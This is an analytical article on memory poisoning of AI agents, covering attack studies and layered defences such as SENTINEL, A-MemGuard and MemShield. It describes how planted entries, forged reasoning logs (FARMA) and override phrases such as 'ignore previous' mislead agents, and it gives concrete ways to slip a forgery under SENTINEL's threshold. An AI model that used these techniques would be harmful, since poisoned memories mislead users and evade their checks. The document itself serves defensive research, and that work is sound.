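# Defence in depth against memory poisoning: whether several partial protections add up to a robust one

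## Agent memory, how it is poisoned, and what a layered defence claims

Memory poisoning is an attack in which someone plants entries in an AI agent's stored memory to mislead it in later tasks. An agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a code repository, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves, but these notes also let an outsider influence the agent weeks after it read the outsider's text.

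Many proposed defences combine several imperfect checks, an approach their designers often call defence in depth. How robust the combination is depends largely on whether the checks miss the same attacks.

### How an agent writes, retrieves and uses a memory

An agent's short-term memory is its context, the text the model can see during one session. It disappears when the session ends, whereas long-term memory stays. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-term memory system as three parts: a store S that holds the entries, a write function W that uses the current context to update the store, and a retrieval function R that takes a query and returns some of the entries. An entry may be a fact about the user, a record of a past task and its outcome, or a procedure, a set of steps the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. A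 poisoned procedure does the most damage because it directly controls what the agent does.

Retrieval usually works by similarity. A typical system converts each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and does the same with the user's new request. It then ranks the entries by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|),

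where q stands for the request and m for the memory entry. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The entries with the highest values go into the model's context. Truth plays no part in the calculation, so a false entry on the right topic ranks as high as a true one.

Suppose an assistant reads its user's mail, and an outsider sends a message falsely saying that choir rehearsals have moved from Tuesday to Thursday. The assistant saves the note "choir rehearsals: Thursdays", as it would any change of schedule. Three weeks later, the user asks it to put the next rehearsal in the calendar. The request matches the note, so the assistant retrieves the note into its context and books Thursday. The user misses Tuesday's rehearsal. The attack would have failed if the assistant had not saved the note, if it had retrieved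 better-matching notes instead, or if it had noticed a conflict with the existing calendar and asked the user.

The attack is hard to trace because its first and last steps are three weeks apart. The email that a filter inspects looks like an ordinary message about a choir, and the calendar activity that a monitor watches later looks like an assistant using its own notes.

### Who can write to memory

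Dash and colleagues consider an attacker without privileged access, who cannot open the memory store, change the agent's instructions or pose as the user. The attacker can only place text where the agent will read it while working, such as on a web page or in an email. That text can then reach the store through four write channels.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What settles the content |
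|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something | The command itself |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any content that seems to fit a rule such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience to procedure | A completed workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user | The agent's judgement that the steps are reusable |

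Only the first channel needs a command. Through the others, the agent decides what to keep, and current systems typically store it without checking that decision. These systems also do not keep reliable provenance, a record of where a memory entry came from and who or what wrote it.

Dash and colleagues sort the attacks that use these channels into six classes. Three carry a strong signal, a pattern that a classifier could in principle find in the raw text. These are direct commands, commands that wait for a condition, and claims that the attacker repeats so often that they survive summarising. The other three carry a weak signal because they look like legitimate content. They are plausible false facts (such as the choir note), invented records of past successes, and tasks arranged so that the agent saves a tainted procedure.

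Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones, to measure how often such attacks work. They ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In the first session of each case, the agent encounters the planted text during an ordinary task. A language model judge then checks whether the memory store contains an entry with the attacker's meaning. In a second session, a user asks a related question, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the planted entry.

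Averaged over the attack classes, planting succeeded in 66.67% of cases on Hermes and 34.25% on OpenClaw. Of the planted entries, 64.70% on Hermes and 17.40% on OpenClaw influenced the second session. Dash and colleagues call the first rate the "attack success rate". For judging whether a defence protects users, a more useful measure is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted, which requires both steps to succeed. Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging over the classes gives roughly 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. The relative difference between the agents is much larger on this measure than on writes alone.

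Design choices account for much of the difference between Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and it loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is present whether or not the agent looks for it. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Plausible false facts entered the store in 64.50% of attempts on Hermes and 8.33% on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues infer that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. The mechanism is plausible, but two agents are weak evidence for a general rule.

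### Why filters against prompt injection leave a gap

Prompt injection is an older and better-known attack than memory poisoning. It uses hostile instructions in text the model reads to change the model's behaviour within the same session. Developers often assume that filters against prompt injection will also protect memory, because both attacks arrive through the same inputs. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters, unmodified, on memory poisoning.

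| Filter | All attacks caught | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its guard, did best but missed about a third of the attacks. Every filter did much worse on weak-signal attacks. Dash and colleagues write in their abstract that existing defences "fail to cover" memory poisoning, but their numbers better fit the wording in their results, that coverage is "incomplete".

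Retraining or adapting the filters for memory poisoning had mixed results. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose to 46.66%, but its detection of strong-signal attacks fell to 48.33%. PromptArmor became slightly worse overall. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because an input filter cannot detect an attack that reads like legitimate content. That seems right for attacks phrased as plausible facts, but it slightly understates the performance of CommandSans, which after retraining caught 61% of attacks and flagged 8.67% of harmless inputs, down from 45%.

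The benchmark covers only one model. In its email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the planted text reaches the agent in a labelled block that the agent is instructed to treat as untrusted. A deployed agent would often get no such warning.

### From laboratory attacks to the field

AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) showed that planted entries can take over an agent's actions, assuming the attacker can write directly to its memory or knowledge base. MINJA (Dong et al., 2025) dropped that assumption and planted entries through ordinary queries to the agent. *Memory poisoning in AI agents* (Schneider, 2026) gives MINJA's success rates as over 95% for planting entries and over 70% for the attack itself on most datasets.

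Most outsiders don't have direct access to the memory store or the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) therefore limits the attacker to sending the user messages, such as emails. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of the planted entries reached memory and about 60% later took effect.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The best count comes from Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), for which the company's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional entries in assistants' memories. Typically, the prompt was attached to a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking the button opened the visitor's own assistant with a ready-made prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant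 to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business, and free tools for making such buttons were already available.

Microsoft's report shows that people are trying to poison assistants' memory. It gives no success rate, and Microsoft notes that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time. All 50 prompts contained telltale wording such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and Microsoft recommends that security teams search for such words. Those searches would miss a planted entry that reads like an ordinary fact, so the count of 50 doesn't show how common weak-signal attacks are.

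Other cases in real products are demonstrations by researchers. Schneider describes one by Johann Rehberger against Google's assistant Gemini. Gemini refused to write to memory while reading an untrusted document, but it kept a conditional instruction from that document in its context and acted on it when the user later typed a common word such as "yes". Google rated the impact low because the attack depends on the user typing such a word. Schneider answers that people type these words in nearly every conversation.

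In December 2025 OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for agentic applications with contributions from more than 100 experts. The sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning". In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that memory poisoning "reshaped behaviour long after the initial interaction", and give an attack on Gemini's memory as the example.

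OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), an essay by a co-lead of that entry, emphasizes persistence, meaning that the system goes on trusting the attacker's content over time. Its main case is MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in the coding assistant Claude Code. A developer who approved an ordinary software installation could let hostile text into the assistant's memory, where it influenced work on unrelated projects. Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt.

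The entry's advice is itself layered. It contains nine guidelines, according to Velida's developer walk-through, *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, including scanning new memories before storage, keeping users' sessions apart and requiring a source for each memory.

### The parts of a layered defence and the ways to test it

A scoring pass, or pass, is one step of a defence. It gives a memory entry a score or verdict, which the defence uses to decide whether to keep, down-rank or remove the entry. A stack is all the passes together with the rule that combines their verdicts. One example is OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, a reference implementation for ASI06, which runs every read and write through a series of detectors and then applies a policy. Designers usually aim a pass at one failure mode, meaning one route by which a poisoned entry enters the store, is retrieved and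 leads the agent to act.

A pass can make two kinds of error. A miss is an attack it lets through, and a false positive is a harmless entry it blocks or down-ranks, such as a true note that a rehearsal has moved. A joint miss is an attack that every pass lets through. An experimenter measures what a stack achieves by comparing its attack success rate with the no-defence baseline, which is the same agent's rate under the same attack with every pass switched off. The result also depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it, whereas a fixed set of test cases does not change in response to the defence.

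An ablation is an experiment that switches off parts of a system to learn what each contributes. A leave-one-out ablation removes one pass at a time from the full stack. A solo run has only one pass switched on. A factorial ablation tests every combination of passes, or 2ⁿ configurations for n passes. With three passes there are eight: the baseline, three solo runs, three stacks with one pass missing and the full stack. With five passes there are 32, and a leave-one-out ablation covers five of them. A factorial ablation is practical when a defence has few settings. Torres and colleagues tested all six combinations of their defence's settings, which are three levels of strictness at the write step and a retrieval screen that is on or off.

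### Two meanings of defence in depth

Defence in depth can mean putting several barriers in front of the same attack. The false choir note might face a check on its sender when the assistant writes it to memory, a penalty for unconfirmed entries when the assistant retrieves it, and a question to the user before the assistant changes the calendar. If the first barrier misses the note, the second may still stop it. Coverage is redundant when more than one barrier stops the same attack, so that losing one does not let the attack through.

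The other sense is complementary coverage, in which each barrier stops a kind of attack that the others do not. A stack might contain a filter for embedded commands, a comparison with older entries to catch false facts, and a review of new procedures. Only the comparison is relevant to the choir note, which contains no command or procedure. If the comparison misses the note, the other two barriers will not catch it. Complementary coverage widens the range of attacks that the stack can handle, but it does not put a second barrier in the way of any single attack.

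Published descriptions of defence in depth seldom distinguish successive barriers from signals combined in a single check. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) uses the term for protection across storage, retrieval, model interaction and user control, which suggests successive barriers. Schneider, a consultant who sells security assessments for agents, recommends four layers. The first combines signals from a text's source, its wording and its departure from expected content. He argues that evading several independent signals at once becomes "exponentially harder". This argument depends on the signals being independent, but a plausible false fact from a trusted colleague's compromised account could satisfy all three.

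The claim that many designers of such stacks make is that several partial passes, each aimed at a different failure mode, are jointly robust. Write A(T) for the attack success rate when the set of passes T is switched on, F for the full stack and ∅ for no passes at all. The claim is then that A(F) is low for every failure mode that the stack is meant to cover. The usual proof is a leave-one-out ablation with the result

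A(F without pass i) < A(∅) for every pass i,

or in words, the stack still beats no defence when any one pass is gone. A stack with redundant coverage can produce this result. So can a stack in which each pass is the only barrier against its kind of attack, provided that the test also includes attacks that the remaining passes stop.

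## How memory defences combine several scoring passes

Whether several partial passes are jointly robust depends on what each pass reads and on the rule that combines their verdicts into one decision. Four published designs differ on both points. Trust-score sanitisation scores an entry when the agent writes it and uses the score again at retrieval. SENTINEL works only at the write step. A-MemGuard and MemShield run only after a user's request has retrieved a handful of entries, which they examine together.

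### Trust-score sanitisation

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for an agent that answers questions about hospital patients by writing and running code. Hospital staff share one memory, from which the agent takes earlier questions and solutions as examples for new ones. The attacker is an ordinary user who follows the MINJA method and adds an instruction to a normal question, saying, for example, that patient A's records have moved and the agent should use patient B's instead. If the agent stores the exchange, a doctor who later asks about A may get B's data.

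The defence begins with a guard that moderates requests and answers. It searches each request for suspicious control characters and for phrases such as "Knowledge:" and "ignore previous", and it can send doubtful cases to a language model. It blocks requests that look too risky before they reach the agent. After the agent has answered, the guard searches the generated code for dangerous operations and may use a model to check whether the code fits the question. Each failed check lowers a trust score by a fixed amount.

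A sanitisation layer then filters what enters memory. It starts with the guard's score, a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts it after further checks. It compares the agent's answer with the correct answer in the dataset, can rerun the code in an isolated environment, and checks for wording typical of the attack, such as "Refer X to Y". It stores an entry if the score is high enough and no critical check has failed. A hospital would not usually have the correct answers, so the test gave the defence more information than it would have in use.

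The write check is meant to stop poisoned entries from being stored, and a retrieval filter is meant to catch those that get past it. The filter lowers each entry's trust score with age, leaves out entries below a threshold, and ranks the rest by trust and by similarity to the new question. It also searches for known poisoning phrases. Sunil and colleagues expected the ageing to make the memory "self-healing", with old attacks gradually losing their influence.

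They ran 101 attack queries against the defence on two models. In each run the same model served as both agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate entries | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Accepted | 0 | 82 |
| Attacks among the accepted entries | 0 | 54 |
| Trust scores of rejected entries | 0 to 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Trust scores of accepted entries | none | all 1.0 |

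With GPT-4o-mini, nothing entered memory. The entries that the sanitisation layer blocked included only two of the 101 attack queries. Sunil and colleagues think the guard probably stopped many of the others earlier, so the run is little evidence of whether the sanitisation layer can distinguish attacks from harmless entries. They acknowledge that the layer also rejected harmless entries.

An empty memory also makes an agent easier to attack. In Sunil and colleagues' experiments without the defence, MINJA succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini when the memory started empty, but in under 7% when it started with six harmless entries, two of them about the patient under attack. The harmless entries competed with the planted ones for the few places in the agent's context. A layer that rejects everything leaves the agent without that protection when an attack next gets through.

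With Gemini-2.0-Flash, about two thirds of the stored entries were attacks. All 54 attacks contained "Knowledge:" instructions, although that phrase is on the guard's list of warning signs. Sunil and colleagues blame overconfidence, since the model gave the maximum score to attacks that came with plausible justifications. They describe the result as a "confidence filter" rather than a security filter. Neither run measured how often the agent later acted on a stored attack, so there is no attack success rate to compare with a no-defence baseline.

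### Why reusing a score adds no protection

Sunil and colleagues simulated the retrieval filter on the 82 accepted entries, using only the trust score and a threshold of 0.5, and it removed none of them. This failure comes from the design and would recur with any model that made the same mistakes at the write step.

Suppose that ageing multiplies an entry's trust t by a factor d, which starts at 1 and shrinks over time. The filter then keeps an entry as long as

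t × d ≥ threshold.

For a new entry, d is 1, so the filter repeats the test that the entry passed when the agent stored it. The entry will pass again unless the filter's threshold is higher. A higher threshold would help if attacks tended to score lower than harmless entries, but raising the threshold at the write step would have the same benefit. In the Gemini run, no threshold could have separated the 54 attacks from the 28 harmless entries, because they all had the same score.

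Ageing doesn't separate them either, since d depends only on an entry's age. If trust halved every 30 days, the filter would keep all 82 entries for a month and then drop them all. This limits how long an attack lasts, but it also drops every true memory of the same age and score, and the attacker can plant the entry again.

A later pass adds protection only if it has evidence that the earlier one lacked. The phrase search that the simulation left out might not add any, because the write check had already looked for similar phrases. Sunil and colleagues suggest using a database that users cannot change to check any claim that a patient's records have moved. Retrieval also provides new evidence, because the defence can then see the user's question and the other entries that match it.

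### A-MemGuard: comparing what memories lead to

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses that evidence. It addresses entries that look harmless alone and mislead only in a particular context. Its example is the memory "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which is reasonable advice until a phishing email arrives.

For each request, A-MemGuard retrieves several related entries, four in the main experiments. For each entry, the model works out what that entry alone would lead it to do and condenses the reasoning into a chain of the form "entity, relation, entity". A language model used as a judge then forms a consensus plan from all the chains and checks each chain against it. The defence drops any entry whose chain does not fit the consensus, and the agent plans from the rest.

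In the choir example, the agent might conclude from three older notes that the rehearsal is on Tuesday, and from the planted note that it is on Thursday. The judge would mark the Thursday chain as inconsistent, and the agent would book Tuesday. The agent would also book Tuesday if the rehearsal really had moved to Thursday, because a true correction also disagrees with the older notes at first.

Wei and colleagues tried two ways to find the chain that differed from the rest, both of which turned the chains into vectors and needed less computation than a language model judge. When they measured each chain's distance from the average, the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time at every threshold they tried. At strict settings, a clustering method could keep the poisoned entries out of the agent's context, but the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell to about 40%. They chose the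 language model judge because it needed no numerical threshold.

The other part of A-MemGuard is a separate store of lessons, meant to keep errors from reinforcing themselves. When a poisoned memory misleads an agent, the agent may save the outcome as a success and copy it later, which makes the next error more likely. The lessons are the chains that the judge rejects. Before acting, the agent converts its draft plan into the same kind of chain and searches the lessons for similar ones. If it finds any, it revises the plan using those lessons, along with a warning that they describe past mistakes.

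The lesson store depends on the consensus check, because lessons come only from chains that the check has flagged. If the check flags one attempt and misses a similar one later, the saved lesson may still stop the later attempt. But if the check never flags a particular kind of attack, the store has no lesson about it and cannot make up for the miss.

Wei and colleagues report that in the test against AgentPoison on a health-records agent, the attack's success at retrieval fell from 100% to about 2% or less, and its success over the whole task fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retrieval method.

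The consensus check also needs enough benign entries to form a consensus. Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. In one of their settings, raising the number of retrieved entries from two to eight cut the attack's success rate over the whole task from 42% to 4%. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, includes an adaptation of A-MemGuard that skips the check when there is only one entry, since there is nothing to compare it with.

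### FARMA and SENTINEL

An attacker who can write enough memory entries can create the consensus among them. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) introduces the SENTINEL defence and an attack, FARMA, that does this with forged records of the agent's own reasoning. The attacker needs write access to memory, for example through a compromised plugin. The forged entries show the agent having already completed a safety step, such as validating a source of patient data, so an agent that trusts its memory skips that step.

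FARMA first adds a few forged entries in neutral language, without words such as "skip" or "ignore" that a keyword filter would catch. It then adds entries that cite the earlier ones as precedent and claim to be consistent with a number of previous runs. After ten rounds in the experiments, the forgeries agreed with one another and outnumbered the honest records, so a search for outliers no longer found them.

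The experiment covered three agents. The attacker wanted a health-records agent to import data without validating it, a question-answering agent to skip its verification searches, and a shopping agent to buy without comparing products. Each trial ran the task once with clean memory and once with poisoned memory, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely in the clean run and did what the attacker wanted in the poisoned one. The paper gives the number of trials as 50 for each result. These are the attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini:

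| Agent | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard, rule-based version | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 48% | 38% | 0% |

On the health-records agent, FARMA also beat the version of A-MemGuard that uses a language model judge, and the results were the same on two other models. With 50 trials, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The attack was weaker on the other two agents, probably because their context included competing evidence, such as passages from a search or a list of products.

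SENTINEL sends each candidate entry through five layers. The first is a keyword filter. The second labels the entry by its declared source and assigns a taint value of 0 for the system and the agent itself, 0.4 for tools and other outside sources, or 1.0 for unrecognised sources. The third rejects entries whose taint is too high. The fourth searches for another set of malicious phrases and computes a risk score from the same taint value. The fifth, the Reasoning Guard, examines entries that look like records of reasoning.

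Some of the layers rely on the same evidence. The keyword filter and the fourth layer both depend on telltale words, and the taint and risk limits both depend on the declared source. A forged memory that uses neutral language and declares an accepted source therefore passes all four layers before the Reasoning Guard.

The paper's ablation on the health-records agent fits this reading. Removing any one of the first four layers left FARMA's success rate at 0%, while removing the Reasoning Guard raised it to 100%. The Reasoning Guard alone kept it at 0%. SENTINEL's designers say the other layers handle other kinds of attack. They may be right, but the ablation doesn't test this because it used only FARMA.

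### How SENTINEL adds up five signals

The Reasoning Guard gives an entry a score on each of five signals.

| Signal | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Provenance anomaly | An outside or unknown source supplies text that claims to be the agent's own reasoning |
| Self-reference mismatch | The entry claims more previous runs than the store has matching entries |
| Suspicious pattern density | The entry has three or more stock phrases such as "established pattern" |
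| Implausible claim | The entry claims a perfect record over a large number of runs |
| Structure check | The entry opens with a phrase typical of forged logs, such as "Decision log update" |

It then computes the forgery score

F = 0.2 s₁ + 0.2 s₂ + 0.2 s₃ + 0.2 s₄ + 0.2 s₅,

where each s is one signal's score between 0 and 1, and rejects the entry if F is greater than 0.5. If every signal is all-or-nothing, one signal gives 0.2, two give 0.4 and three give 0.6. Three signals must therefore fire, and no single signal can block an entry however clear its evidence is.

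Pattern density scores 0.5 for three stock phrases, 0.75 for four or five, and 1 for six or more. If two other signals fire fully and the entry contains three stock phrases, the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. This does not exceed the threshold, so the Reasoning Guard accepts the entry. A fourth stock phrase would raise the sum to 0.55, and the guard would block the entry.

An attacker can also disable two signals at once by not stating the number of previous runs in the entry, because self-reference mismatch and implausible claim both depend on that number. This lowers the entry's highest possible score from 1.0 to 0.6. If the entry also arrives under the agent's own name, the provenance signal stays at zero and the score cannot exceed 0.4. The Reasoning Guard would then accept the entry even if it consisted largely of stock phrases.

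The published attack triggered enough signals, but the 0% result is less surprising than it looks because SENTINEL's designers drew up the list of stock phrases by analysing FARMA's own templates. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports a preliminary test in which the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection against a reworded version of the attack.

The high threshold should at least protect harmless entries. In the paper's test, SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless reasoning records. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) reproduced the 0% success rate for the original forgeries. However, they report that SENTINEL blocked 33–50% of legitimate operations in their own tests, which included genuine logs worded like forgeries.

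### MemShield: metadata first, then a model

FARMA's repeated entries defeat a consensus check, but repetition can leave traces outside the text. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), a design presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, looks for those traces in an entry's metadata: its writer, the time of writing and a tag for the session or context it came from. It targets coordinated poisoning, in which at least two of the four entries the agent retrieves are attacks that share writers, arrive close together and reuse a context tag. It does not cover attacks that need only one entry, such as the choir note.

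A structural detector computes three numbers for each batch of retrieved entries:

- temporal burst: the share of pairs whose entries were written within a set time of each other
- provenance overlap: 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
- context overlap: the largest share of entries with the same context tag.

The detector takes a weighted sum of the results from its scoring passes and uses a logistic function to convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1. It flags a batch if its score is higher than those of 95% of harmless batches.

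Deshmukh and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. The answer in three of the four retrieved entries is yes, and one writer added all three in a single session, two seconds apart. The fourth is an older, genuine definition. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, which gives a temporal burst of 0.50. The four entries have two different writers, which gives a provenance overlap of 0.50, and three have the same tag, which gives a context overlap of 0.75. The overall score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the detector flags the batch without analysing the entries' text.

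If the detector doesn't flag a batch, a language model judge reads each entry and gives the probability that it is malicious. The highest of the four probabilities becomes the batch's score. Deshmukh and colleagues set the judge's threshold by split-conformal calibration, a method that scores a sample of harmless batches and picks a cut-off that few of them exceed. With a target error rate α of 0.05 and N = 30 harmless batches, the chance that the judge wrongly flags a new harmless batch is at most

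α + 1/(N + 1) = 0.05 + 1/31 ≈ 0.082.

The bound is an average over settings, and it assumes that new harmless batches resemble those in the sample.

The combination is a three-tier cascade. The defence blocks any batch the detector flags, asks the judge about the rest, and accepts whatever the judge doesn't flag. The test covered every combination of four models, three retrieval methods and four datasets, 48 settings in all, with 30 harmless and 60 poisoned batches in each. The slides list two kinds of attack, but Deshmukh and Das put the number at 12 in the abstract of *MemShield*.

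| | Judge alone | Detector alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of poisoned batches caught, average | 38% | 99% | 99% |
| Lowest average for any model | 0% | 99% | 99% |

The judge caught no attacks on Mistral-7B. That model gave some harmless entries a probability close to 1, so calibrating the judge to limit false positives pushed its threshold up to 1, which no attack could exceed. On average, the judge added nothing measurable to the detector's 99%, but every attack in the test was coordinated, which suited the detector.

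The judge adds false positives. The bound of 0.082 on the false positive rate covers only the judge, but the cascade also blocks harmless batches that the detector flags by mistake, a rate the chosen threshold sets at about 5%. The combined rate could therefore reach roughly 0.13. Deshmukh and colleagues measured an average of 0.096, which is plausible for the whole cascade but contradicts the abstract's claim that the cascade stays within 0.082.

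The number of judge calls the detector saves depends on how many batches are poisoned. Deshmukh and colleagues report 67.8% fewer calls, but two thirds of the batches in the test were poisoned. The detector skips the judge only when it flags a batch, so a harmless batch nearly always goes on to the judge. If one batch in a hundred were poisoned, the same detector would save only about 6% of the calls.

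### Three rules for combining verdicts

The simplest rule is to block an entry if any pass flags it. An attack is then stopped even if only one pass detects it, as complementary coverage requires. Adding a pass can only reduce the number of attacks that get through, as long as the other passes keep working as before. It can also only increase the number of false positives, because no pass can reverse another's mistaken block.

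A weighted sum lets weak evidence accumulate, so an entry that looks slightly wrong in four ways may exceed the threshold even though no single pass would have blocked it. It also prevents one false alarm from blocking a legitimate memory. However, an attack that only one pass detects may get through. In SENTINEL, if only one pass detected a new attack, it would add 0.2 to the score and the entry would still be stored. A sum in which no single weight reaches the threshold is therefore poorly suited to passes that each target a different failure mode.

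A designer can avoid this by giving some checks a veto. Sunil and colleagues do this by requiring both a high trust score and no critical failure. A veto blocks an attack only if its check detects the attack, and the checks missed the 54 attacks that were accepted.

A cascade runs the passes that need the least computation first and stops as soon as one reaches a decisive verdict. Its safety depends on which verdicts can stop it early. In MemShield only a flag can, so the cascade blocks exactly the batches it would block if both passes always ran and either could object. If the first pass could also accept entries, an attack that it wrongly accepted would never reach the better pass. MemShield would need to allow early acceptance to save much computation when most batches are harmless, but the judge could then no longer catch attacks that the detector had cleared.

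Some checks have outcomes other than keeping or blocking an entry. A-MemGuard's consensus check removes an entry, but a match in its lesson store only makes the agent reconsider its plan, so the user need not lose a memory because of a mistaken lesson. *MemSentry* (2026) describes a framework that can accept a memory operation, send it for review or quarantine it before it changes the store. An intermediate verdict is useful for a true correction, such as a changed rehearsal day, provided that the reviewer has some evidence beyond the score that flagged it.

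Designers also nest one rule inside another. Any of SENTINEL's rejecting layers can block an entry, and the last of these layers uses a weighted sum to decide. If a forgery passes the earlier layers, the stack's decision depends on whether that sum exceeds 0.5.

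## When partial protections add up: the probability of a joint miss

When any pass may block an entry, an attack gets through only if every pass misses it. The stack's protection therefore depends on its joint miss rate, the share of attacks that all its passes miss. Under this rule, the attack success rate can't exceed the joint miss rate, and it may be lower because the agent may ignore a planted entry that reaches it. With a weighted sum like SENTINEL's, the attack success rate can exceed the joint miss rate, because the sum can let through an attack that one of its signals detected.

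The miss rates of the separate passes don't determine the joint miss rate. Two passes that each miss 20% of attacks may let anywhere from 0% to 20% past both, depending on how many of the same attacks they miss.

### The joint-miss identity

Suppose that one pass misses a share p₁ of attacks and another misses a share p₂. Their joint miss rate is

joint miss = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. The identity follows from the definition of correlation. For each pass, give an attack the value 1 if the pass misses it and 0 if not. The covariance of the two values is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives r, and solving for the joint miss rate gives the identity.

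With two passes that each miss 20%, the square root is 0.16, so the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.16r.

| How the misses relate | r | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | −0.25 | 0% |
| They are independent | 0 | 4% |
| They are partly correlated | 0.5 | 12% |
| They are the same attacks | 1 | 20% |

People who multiply miss rates assume that r is 0. If r is 0.5, three times as many attacks get through as they expect. The second pass still stops 8 of every 20 attacks that the first one missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, make the same point about safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Correlation shrinks the gain from a second safeguard, but the gain disappears only if the second misses everything that the first misses.

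A weaker pass can add nothing even when its misses are only modestly correlated with those of the stronger one. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the correlation, r, cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. Suppose one pass misses 10% of attacks and another misses 40%, including all of that 10%. The joint miss rate is 10%, so the weaker pass adds nothing, yet r is only about 0.41. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the two miss rates.

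The identity also requires both passes to judge the same input. If one pass rewrites an entry before the next one reads it, miss rates measured separately may not hold when the passes run in sequence. An experiment also breaks this condition if it uses an attack designed separately for each pass and then compares which attacks worked. It shows whether an attacker can achieve the same goal against each pass with a text tailored to that pass, but not whether a single text would get past both.

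### Misses that don't overlap and catches that don't overlap

Designers often describe passes as complementary without distinguishing two situations. The passes may miss different attacks, or they may catch different attacks.

Suppose the two passes that each miss 20 of 100 attacks never miss the same attack. Together they then catch all 100. Their coverage is redundant for the 60 attacks that both catch and complementary for the 40 that only one catches.

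Two weaker passes cannot stop every attack. If each catches only 40 out of 100 attacks, together they stop at most 80, and 20 get through. This best case requires the two passes to catch entirely different attacks. If the catches were independent, 36 would get through, and if both passes caught the same attacks, 60 would.

Two protections have the lowest possible joint miss rate on a test set when they catch entirely different attacks, but then there is no second barrier against any attack in the set. If only the comparison with older notes can catch a false choir note, an attacker who finds a wording that gets past it will succeed every time. If the catches were independent, the other pass would still stop 40% of those attempts.

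### Why separately built passes fail together

Two passes may not miss independently, even if different teams build them without talking to each other. Software engineers hoped for independent failures when they proposed having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, why the failures would usually not be independent.

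Their argument starts from the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), which is the probability that a version chosen at random fails on x. Two versions from separate teams both fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)², so for any one input they are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, and the average over all inputs is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

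The first term on the right is the product that independence predicts. The variance is positive unless every input that can occur is equally difficult. Programs written by separate teams therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicated.

For memory poisoning, read "pass" for "version" and "attack" for "input". Suppose that half the attacks are easy, so that each pass misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each pass misses 50%. Each pass misses 30% on average, and multiplying the averages predicts a joint miss rate of 9%. The true rate is

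0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.005 + 0.125 = 13%.

The difference of 4 percentage points is the variance of the difficulty. When the first pass misses an attack, the probability that the attack is hard rises from 50% to 83%. The second pass therefore misses 43% of the attacks that reach it, although it would miss only 30% of all attacks.

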